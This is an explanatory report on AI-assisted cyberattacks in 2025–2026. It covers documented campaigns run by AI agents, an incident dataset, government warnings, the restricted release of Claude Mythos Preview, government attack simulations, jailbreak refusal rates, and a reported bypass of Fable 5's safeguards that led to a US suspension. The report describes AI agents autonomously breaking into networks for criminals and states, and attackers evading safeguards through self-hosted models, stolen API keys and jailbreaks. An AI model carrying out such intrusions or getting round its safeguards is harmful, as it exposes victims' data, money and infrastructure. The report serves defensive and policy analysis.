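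An attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another. Cybersecurity Dive's coverage of Google's September report described a Chinese espionage group that used a tool for moving between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. Google had also found services that sell anonymous access to the best commercial models and automatically register new accounts. A legal duty for AI companies to tell each other about abusive accounts would make such switching harder, but it wouldn't affect models that attackers run themselves. Another group with suspected links to China appears to have run open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, so AI companies couldn't see its requests and the victims supplied the computing power.

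The effect of safeguards on frontier models against a system like this depends on which steps need a frontier model. If only the best models can reliably turn a patch into a working exploit, cutting off access to them would cripple the system, even if local models could still do the simpler work. If a local model can also write the exploit, the attackers would carry on with some loss of speed or reliability. The answer will change as downloadable models improve. In either case, installing fixes promptly would have protected the targeted sites, since exploit_agent was built to attack sites that had not done so.

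## How many attacks have used AI, and how good the evidence is

The Claude Code campaign and exploit_agent are two of the better-documented attacks involving AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public dataset, listed 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, compiles it from published reports. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), he said he wanted to know how much attackers really use AI, and admitted that he had "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong".

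The dataset has five incidents from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. In 197 of the 289, AI assisted a person who ran the attack. AI acted semi-autonomously in another 67 and autonomously in 25. None of the 2024 incidents were semi-autonomous or autonomous, but 16% of those in 2025 and 45% of those in 2026 were.

Miessler counts 25 attacks that AI ran on its own, but Google called exploit_agent the first fully automated attack it had identified. Miessler's category is probably broader than Google's.

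### What the grades mean

Miessler grades each incident by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI. In the 146 "confirmed" cases, the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator has said that attackers used AI and has evidence such as usage logs or malware that calls a language model. In the 110 "strong" cases, a credible security firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as code that a model seems to have written. The other 33 are "suspected" because the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claims.

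A case can be graded as confirmed without outsiders having checked it. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code campaign meets the standard, although the logs behind it remain private. Only 57 of the 289 incidents had two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the confirmed ones had fewer than two. The grade also covers only whether attackers used AI, not whether they succeeded or needed AI to do so.

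The "strong" cases have a different weakness. In a March study of how attackers use AI, Microsoft (2026) pointed to emoji and conversational comments in malicious code as signs that a model had helped write it, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*. But programmers now routinely use AI, and attackers often download other people's tools, so the model may have helped someone who had nothing to do with the attack. Attackers can also delete the comments, and then their use of AI may never be detected.

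Other incident trackers add little independent confirmation. The OECD's automated monitor labels incidents using news articles. Its entry on the Claude Code campaign, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), draws on a Daily Caller article that repeated Anthropic's own estimate of Claude's share of the work. MIT's timeline of serious AI incidents relies on voluntary reports, and MIT warns that this leads to some sampling bias.

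### What the totals leave out

Attacks using AI have almost certainly become more common, but the dataset doesn't reliably show how fast. Some of the increase comes from better reporting, because AI companies and security firms now look for AI use and publish what they find. But many victims don't disclose attacks, and attacks that use self-hosted models are easy to miss, so the true number could be much higher than 289 even if the reported growth is exaggerated. Miessler's sources name the model in only 119 cases. The dataset also can't show what share of all attacks used AI, because it has no matching count of attacks that didn't.

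The growing share of autonomous attacks is more informative because it doesn't depend directly on how many reports appear each year, though it is still affected by what people find worth reporting. By 2026, an agent breaking into a company was much more newsworthy than a phishing email written with a chatbot. Anthropic said the cases in its latest misuse report "aren't typical misuse".

The count also depends on what is defined as an attack. All five of the 2023 incidents and ten of the 27 from 2024 involve faked voices or faces, such as a phone call in an executive's cloned voice. Voice cloning uses different software from the models that write exploits, so safeguards on a model like Claude would not have prevented most of these frauds. A single disclosure can also produce several entries. Five of the 2024 incidents concern state-linked groups whose use of ChatGPT became public in the same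 month.

Many of the publishers sell AI or protection against attacks that use it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it released its September 2026 misuse report, the Associated Press noted (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). The National (2026) quoted a user on X complaining that the media repeated unverifiable claims from Anthropic. But companies with something to sell don't always play up the threat. Microsoft said in March that it had not yet seen attackers use AI agents on a large scale. By the end of the year, governments were reporting such attacks.

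### Warnings from four governments

On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed attacks by AI agents. In *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, it said every attack it knew of had succeeded, but two days later its director, Florian Schütz, told the broadcaster SRF that four of five had. Three had targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those had succeeded without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Nobody knew who was behind the attacks.

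By 2 December the count had reached ten institutions, with three successful attacks. Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reported that the attackers had tried to break into six cantonal authorities and succeeded at one. They had also broken into an IT provider and an educational institution, but failed at two financial companies. Early official figures can be as unsettled as a company's. The number of successful attacks fell from four to three while the total doubled, and it is unclear why. The agency may have reclassified a case or changed what it was counting.

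The University of Lugano disclosed that attackers had taken data on about 8,000 of its users. Its operations director, Alan Valnegri, said that an automated agent had apparently searched the network and exploited a flaw in form-building software. The logs showed that the attacker had opened all the files at once, which suggested automation, but an ordinary script could have done the same. The Swiss agency has shared technical indicators with infrastructure operators, but it has not published the evidence for AI use in each case or named the models.

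In *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, Constantin (2026) quoted Schütz as saying that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. The Swiss agency described agents exploiting known vulnerabilities and easily guessed passwords, and told companies to install critical fixes on internet-facing systems within 24 hours.

A few days earlier, India had warned about fraud at financial firms and companies that process payments. Attackers had altered business records or approval settings, and the firms' own payment systems then sent out the money as if the transactions were legitimate. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reported that CERT-In, the country's cybersecurity response agency, had not revealed the amounts or blamed any group. In a separate warning about attacks on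 financial firms, the agency named a group called Crafty Falcon. It also said that in one campaign AI agents had cut the time between break-in and final damage from days to a few hours. Speed helps in this kind of fraud because attackers can finish before anyone reconciles the accounts. An independent check on changes to payment records could have stopped the payments whether or not the attackers used AI.

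Italy and Britain issued similar warnings in the same week as Switzerland. Italy's incident response team said it had directly observed AI agents breaking into a large number of systems within a few hours. Britain's cybersecurity agency had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. The agencies share information, so their warnings are not entirely independent. But they also had their own cases to draw on, and they have less to gain commercially than an AI company or a security firm. Together, their warnings are better evidence of a real increase than the dataset's totals.

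Several of the warnings mentioned the same free tools, including ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, which give an AI model the software it needs to test and attack networks. The Swiss agency said the number of such tools online had almost doubled since October. But the number of tools available is only a rough guide to how much attackers use them. In a companion index of 154 open-source attack frameworks, Miessler found reports of attackers using only 14 in real operations, and he could link seven to confirmed breaches.

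### An internet provider and a cryptocurrency exchange

Attackers used one of these tools in an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. Maniath and Jasmin (2026) described the intrusion in a report for Microsoft on 1 December, *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*. The attackers were searching subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered. Within 13 minutes they had planted backdoors on three more servers. When a login or connection failed, they changed their approach and tried again, often while other parts of the attack continued.

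The compromised machines had been communicating with a server that hosted a CyberStrikeAI control panel. This is stronger evidence of AI use than speed or coding style, since it connects the intrusion to a specific AI tool. But Microsoft could not tell how the operator and the AI had divided the work, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) noted that Microsoft did not call the attack fully autonomous. Microsoft suspects that attackers used similar tools in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a national rail operator and a government organisation. It could not definitively link the intrusions to one attacker, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Microsoft links AI-driven attacks to ISP and rail provider intrusions*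 (2026).

ThreatBook, which owned CyberStrikeAI, discontinued the tool in late November because attackers were abusing it. The operator had replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of ARTEX by the time Microsoft published its report.

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and The Record reported in November that the FBI had blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that this tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed AI. If he is right, Binance needed tighter limits on what its tool could do, and stricter safeguards on the models available to hackers would have done little to prevent the theft.

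### Criminals in Anthropic's misuse reports

The government warnings contain little about how attackers work with a model day to day. Anthropic can see more because the attackers use its service. Its August 2025 misuse report described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then demanded money to keep it private. Another criminal sold ransomware that they apparently could not have written without Claude.

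A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described larger operations. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, used one stolen login token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another theft, they took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected to European politics, and broke into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions.

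The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model and bill a customer's account for it. The ShinyHunters affiliates also switched to victims' keys when they found them. Stolen keys undermine identity checks, because a vetted customer's key still looks legitimate after a criminal steals it. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed to reach it.

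Anthropic's evidence has improved since the Claude Code report. The September report includes internet addresses and domains that defenders can search for, which critics had asked for in 2025. Microsoft had also independently described how a suspected Russian espionage group infected people through hotel wi-fi. Anthropic saw the same group using Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

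The evidence for uplift is weaker. Anthropic judged uplift by the speed, scale and depth of each operation, and concluded that such campaigns would previously have required teams of skilled people. That seems plausible for the activist, who also built a searchable database of tens of millions of stolen records. But, as with the Claude Code campaign, there was no similar attacker working without a model to compare against. Anthropic also found that people still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to make money from them.

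### Comparing the attacks

A campaign that began on 25 September 2026 shows how cheap automated attacks have become. A hacker used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites and broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. Forlini reported in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026) that the hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek models and Claude Code, or roughly $50 per break-in.

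| Attack | Attacker | What the AI did | Model | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code campaign, 2025 | Chinese state group, according to Anthropic | Most hands-on work, with human approvals | Commercial | Account bans, after several break-ins |
| Exploit_agent | Unknown | Everything from studying patches to breaking in | Commercial and self-hosted | Not disclosed |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Criminals | Nearly all the work in one theft | Commercial, partly on stolen keys | Account bans, after the thefts |
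| French-speaking activist | One person | Ran several agents at once and helped write exploits | Commercial, on stolen keys | Anthropic's intervention, after at least 14 break-ins |
| September website campaign | One hacker | Ran unattended once started | DeepSeek and Claude Code | Most of the websites withstood it |
| Swiss institutions | Unknown | Searched for and exploited weaknesses | Not disclosed | Seven of ten targets withstood it |
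| Internet provider | Unknown | Unclear | Not disclosed | Contained within hours, according to Faisal |
| Indian payment fraud | Unknown | Unclear | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Binance theft | North Korea, according to the FBI | Attackers hijacked the victim's tool | Binance's own tool | Not stopped in time |

*Microsoft Says AI Hacking Tool Breached an ISP in 13 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) is the source for the internet provider's containment time, which is less certain than the other details of that case.

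The table can't show whether attackers prefer commercial models, because Anthropic's reports cover only people who used Claude. The governments that warned of AI agents in November have mostly not said which models the attackers used, so it is hard to estimate how many of these attacks a safeguard on commercial models could have affected.

In the cases where Anthropic intervened, at least some victims had already lost data. Bans may have prevented later attacks, but there is no way to count how many. Most targets in the September website campaign and the Swiss cases kept the attackers out, so ordinary defences stopped more break-ins than any known action by an AI company.

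The amount of work the AI did is also a poor guide to how much damage an attack caused. The $6.3 billion Binance theft depended on months of human preparation. Several of the most serious compromises in Anthropic's September report came from operations in which a person directed every step. Automation seems to matter most for the number of victims, since an attacker who pays $50 per break-in can afford to attack organisations that were once not worth the effort.

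## Claude Mythos Preview, held back because of its hacking ability

The Claude Code campaign and exploit_agent both relied on models that anyone could pay to use. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to keep a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, away from attackers by not selling it to the public. It was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic judged it better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company thought the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

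Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted release, argued that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, so defenders needed to fix their software first. Anthropic also acknowledged that its safeguards weren't ready. It wanted better ways to detect and block dangerous outputs before offering a model this capable more widely, and it planned to try them first on a less capable Claude Opus model.

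### Who got the model and what they found

Project Glasswing had eleven outside launch partners. Seven were large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to search their own software and open-source code for vulnerabilities, examine finished programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

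Anthropic had already spent several weeks using the model to look for zero-days and had found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. Developers have fixed the flaws in all three projects. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew without revealing the details now.

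In its 2 June update, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and that it was adding about 150 organisations. That figure counts all the flaws found, whether or not they have been fixed. Fixing has sped up too. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), but that total doesn't show how many of them Mythos Preview had found.

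*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, collects the partners' own accounts, which were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that Mythos Preview could chain minor bugs into serious exploits, and this helped them decide which minor bugs to fix.

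The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, were less impressed. They had reportedly used several AI scanners already, and Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard test because so many people and programs have already searched its code, and most software has had far less scrutiny.

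### The British government's simulated attacks

Outsiders could not buy Mythos Preview to check these claims, but the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, got access. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute first gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

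Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attacker has to link dozens of steps. So the institute built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from the first survey to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

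According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute later found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 finished the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts and scored 71.4% on expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview in that comparison. The differences are too small, and the runs too few, to establish which model was better.

The AI Security Institute first tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the institute, reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in the same round. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation centred on industrial control systems that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

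Both simulations were easier than attacking a well-run company. The model started with network access, so it didn't have to break in. Nobody was watching for intruders, the network lacked common defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

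The AI Security Institute's latest test removes some of these doubts. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

| Simulated network | Model | Runs that succeeded |
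|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company) | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Mythos Preview, early version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
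| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in earlier simulations. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

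Even so, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that Zero Energy had no security team watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results describe what a user could do after getting past all of those safeguards.

A second outside test suggests that the missing security team matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities and posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra completed all of Irregular's short network attack tasks but scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AI models have become much better at breaking into systems, but on this measure they have not become noticeably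 better at avoiding detection.

### How large the jump was

In its June review, Epoch AI assessed whether Mythos Preview was as big an advance as Anthropic had suggested. It considered finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them separately, and reached a different conclusion for each.

For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index and plotted the models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. One of the benchmarks gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in some browsers, and scores its progress towards running arbitrary code. According to Epoch, some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they were comparing GPT-5.5 with the early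 version of Mythos Preview, or using tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The gain in finding vulnerabilities is harder to measure because no public benchmark for it was still difficult enough. Epoch instead counted serious, publicly recorded vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this increase may be due to spending rather than the model's ability, because Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million in use of the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

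Some evidence supports this. AISLE, a startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than picking it out of millions of lines of code. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This could still save defenders a lot of time, since a person usually has to check each report.

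Epoch's findings fit well with Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, which earlier models were already good at. Attackers also need working exploits, and Mythos Preview had improved most at producing them, so selling it to everyone without good safeguards would probably have helped attackers more than defenders.

Models' hacking ability was already improving quickly before this jump. The AI Security Institute measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate at which even a seven-month lead would not last long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each at least eight hours of expert work, on every attempt, so the test could not measure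 the limit of its ability.

### OpenAI's access for vetted defenders

OpenAI gave users different levels of access rather than holding back a whole model. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on, while vetted defenders could get GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. OpenAI also ran Daybreak, which Epoch counted with Glasswing as part of the surge in spending on finding flaws.

This approach has since had to cover much more dangerous models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating when it launched the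 model in November, and the AI Security Institute said its Zero Energy results supported that rating for both models.

OpenAI therefore depends heavily on safeguards that work request by request. OpenAI reports that on its own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got through this layer, though other layers may catch some of these. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests and monitors more of the user's activity.

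Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In October, it expanded its verification programme, which now has three levels of access and lets qualifying security professionals use its most capable models with fewer blocks. Glasswing members are moving into one of those levels. Both companies now rely on knowing who their users are, so stolen API keys, like those in Anthropic's September misuse report, are a more serious problem than when they gave attackers access only to an ordinary model.

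### The attacks that governments fear

Many arguments for controlling these models concern attacks that have not happened yet, and the tests support some of these fears much better than others.

The best-supported fear is mass exploitation of unpatched systems. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in November of an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers could now exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities at enormous scale. Epoch's index measures much of the necessary ability, since most of its benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Such attacks cost little, and exploit_agent has already carried them out against real websites on a smaller scale.

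But attackers don't need a model like Mythos Preview for this. The NCSC attributed the rise in AI-assisted attacks since September largely to free hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It added that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

A wave of new zero-day attacks is also plausible, given how many unknown flaws Anthropic and its partners found in a few months, but so far it has not appeared on the scale of the discoveries. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer without a comparable rise in attacks. British officials were still saying much the same in early November. Google counted more exploited zero-days in 2026, but the increase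 was small compared with the thousands of flaws defenders were finding. Attackers may be lagging behind, or they may have little reason to spend money on zero-days while so many known flaws remain unpatched.

The most alarming warnings are about attacks on infrastructure. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, and that hospitals and water treatment plants would be among the targets. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) carries Axios's account of the letter. *Cyber chief*, from the NCSC, forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years.

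The tests on ordinary company networks are relevant to hospitals because an attacker can disrupt care by locking office computers and patient records. The evidence on industrial equipment is thinner. Cooling Tower is the closest test, and the early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the test's ordinary IT sections before reaching the industrial part. The newer version's three successes show that a model can get through an undefended simulation, but not that it could damage a real plant with engineers on duty and its own safety systems.

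The evidence is weakest for a fully automated break-in at a well-defended organisation. None of the published simulations included defenders who fought back, and Irregular's model failed against the hardest targets. But models quickly went from succeeding 3 times in 10 on The Last Ones to 12 times in 12 on Zero Energy, so it would be unwise to count on well-defended organisations staying safe from such attacks for long.

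### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had helped researchers find a different kind of weakness, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Each company had found weaknesses separately. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, and much of the internet relies on a few standard methods.

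The companies told the US government about the discoveries, consulted it on what to disclose, and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move to those standards themselves in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

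Anthropic had already published results of this kind from Mythos Preview. In July, it described how researchers had used the model to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its type. Neither result affected systems in use. More recently, Anthropic published papers on possible weaknesses in two post-quantum methods. The companies say this work is unrelated to the secret findings.

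Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards, or said whether the findings broke them or only weakened the mathematics behind them. Without these details, people online guessed that banking or large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days.

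There is a good argument for keeping the method secret. A software maker can patch a bug in one program, but if a cryptographic method fails, everyone who uses it has to replace it, which can take years. Naming the method would show attackers where to look in the meantime. But two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could too, and the companies pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Secrecy probably gives organisations some time to switch, but it also makes it harder for them to know which of their systems are affected and decide what to replace first.

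### What holding the model back achieved

Some independent observers supported Anthropic's decision. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepted the case for giving the industry time to prepare. A critic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. The institute's later tests resolved part of that complaint, but they did not establish how much human help had gone into Anthropic's own discoveries, which the critic had also asked about.

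The clearest benefit was that defenders could search important software for flaws before attackers had the same model. It is much harder to tell whether this prevented attacks. There was no matching rise in exploitation by November, which is consistent with Glasswing having worked, but GPT-5.5 was on public sale for most of that time and did not cause a catastrophe either. OpenAI's safeguards may have worked, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared.

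Mythos Preview's lead over rivals was short. Five weeks after the announcement, Schneier (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that a comparable model was already available to everyone, though this overstates how close the two were, since the version Glasswing partners used was some months ahead of GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index. Open-weight models took longer to catch up, but by November people could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The AI Security Institute found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it performs about as well as Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview.

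Anthropic alone decided who was important enough to get the model. All eleven launch partners were American, and most were very large companies. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, described access as limited to "a few major technology companies". That is a fair description of the named partners, but it omits about 40 less prominent members. Hospitals and local authorities could benefit indirectly because they run software that the partners fixed, but they still had to install the patches. Restricting access to the model did not protect systems whose owners had not installed earlier patches.

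Anthropic's decision to withhold the model also could not stop other companies from releasing theirs, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks. On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic itself put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

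## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 offline

Three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of vetted defenders could use. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

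Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards heavily before the launch. SC Media reported that about 100,000 attempts to break them in a public contest produced two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government the release date several times and officials had not objected.

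### From a phone call to a shutdown

Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 give security help that its safeguards were supposed to block, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

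Accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on X that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (reported by Tom's Hardware). The fix eventually took about two weeks, so withdrawal was the only practical option that afternoon.

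Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg reported, in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not say why the restriction was necessary.

The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all of them. American security teams also lost access to Mythos 5, although the order was not aimed at them.

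The models were still offline on the evening of 18 June, when Herrera and Nolan wrote that it was unclear how they would come back. Some accounts wrongly say that the models returned that day, perhaps because Politico had reported earlier in the day that the two sides were working on a deal.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July.

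### The dispute over severity

Anthropic maintained throughout that the bypass was minor. In its 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that it had seen the technique find a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the order ended, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had not mentioned this. Exploit code is more worrying than a list of flaws, but every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5.

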